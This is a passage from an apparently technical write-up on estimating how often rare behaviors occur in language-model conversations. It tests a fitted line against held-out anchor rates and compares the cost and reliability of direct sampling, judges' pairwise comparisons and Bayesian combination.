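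Most of the 22 unmeasured behaviors are rarer than any anchor, so the test should include predictions for behaviors rarer than those used to fit the line. Here the analyst holds out the two rarest measured behaviors and one from the middle of the range.

| Use | Scale value | Measured rate | Rate from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 2.0 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 55 |
| Fitted | 1.6 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 190 |
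| Fitted | 0.9 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Fitted | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Fitted | 0.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Held out | 1.2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 660 |
| Held out | 0.0 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Held out | −0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 37,000 |

The fitted line is log rate = 1.35 × scale value − 4.44. It is within a factor of 1.2 of all five anchors used to fit it, but it misses the three held-out anchors by factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.7.

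### What would count as success or failure

The developer should set the standard before seeing these results. One reasonable rule would be to consider the method calibrated over the tested range if all three predictions are within a factor of three of the measured rates, and a failure if any is off by more than a factor of ten. Results in between would require more anchors. The right factors depend on the decision, since a developer whose estimate is 100 times below the acceptable limit can tolerate a larger error than one whose estimate is just below it.

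The illustration passes by this rule, but three predictions are a weak test. A method with a 40% chance of coming within a factor of three on any one behavior would pass about 6% of the time. The analyst can repeat the test with other sets of three behaviors (there are 56 in all), but these tests share the same eight rates and the same judges.

The line overestimated how often both rare behaviors occur, and the error was larger for the rarer one. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because the line predicts 27 cases of the rarest behavior in a million conversations, and the chance of seeing ten or fewer would then be well under 0.1%. For an unmeasured behavior with a scale value of −1.5, the line gives a frequency of 1 in 2.9 million. Refitting the line to all eight anchors gives 1 in 7.4 million, and the million conversations are too few to show which estimate is closer. The test supports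 estimates down to about 1 in 100,000, but not the estimates for rarer behaviors that the developer most wanted.

The unmeasured behaviors provide a further check. If the line gives a probability of 1 in 50,000 for one of them, the sample should contain about 20 cases. If it contains none, the estimate is wrong, even if all three held-out predictions were good.

The scoring rule can hide errors in the predicted rates of rare behaviors. Williams and colleagues scored each predicted rate by the probability it gave the observed count. This works well for a single behavior, but in an average over many behaviors, a twofold error for a behavior that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations counts about 100 times as much as a twofold error for one that occurs in 1 in 100,000. The ratio of predicted to measured rates gives both errors equal weight and is easier to compare with a safety limit. *Estimating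 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes scoring rules designed for very small probabilities.

### When to sample more or ask directly

More sampling is better than pairwise comparisons for behaviors slightly too rare for the existing count to measure. Suppose judges cost $60 an hour and each conversation costs one cent to sample and grade. The 204 comparisons by 30 judges would then cost about $3,000, which would also buy 300,000 conversations. Those would contain about ten cases of a behavior that occurs in 1 in 30,000 conversations, and estimating its rate would require no link function or assumptions about judges. Finding ten cases of a one-in-10-million behavior would cost about $1 million. Comparisons are much cheaper for behaviors that rare, but nobody can check their results at that level.

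Sampling and comparisons can also be combined. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes Bayesian methods, which start with an estimate from experts' judgments and revise it with new data. Suppose the comparisons give a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the held-out errors suggest giving this about as much weight as two cases in 200,000 conversations. If 300,000 sampled conversations then contain no cases, the combined estimate is two in 500,000, or 1 in 250,000.

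The test should include direct estimation because it takes less time. A judge who spends a minute on each of the 30 behaviors finishes in half an hour, and the analyst can correct the answers with the same five anchors. If the corrected estimates predict the three held-out rates as well as the comparisons do, the comparisons aren't worth the extra 1.2 hours per judge. The estimates are likely to do as well here, because the behaviors' rates differ by several powers of ten and comparisons work best for items that are close together.
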